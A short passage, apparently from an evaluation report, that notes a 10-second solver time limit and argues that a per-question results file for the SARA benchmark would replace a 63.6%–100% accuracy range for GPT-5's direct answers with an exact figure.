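| Time limit for the solver | – | 10 seconds | – | 10 seconds |

The row for failed outputs is the least informative, because the published counts, unlike those for DatalogBench, do not separate the causes.

Identifying which questions each system answered requires a file with one line per question, since a table of totals doesn't show this. Each line would give every system's outcome and the cause of any failure. For SARA, the file would have 100 lines and would replace the range of 63.6% to 100% for GPT-5's direct answers with an exact figure.
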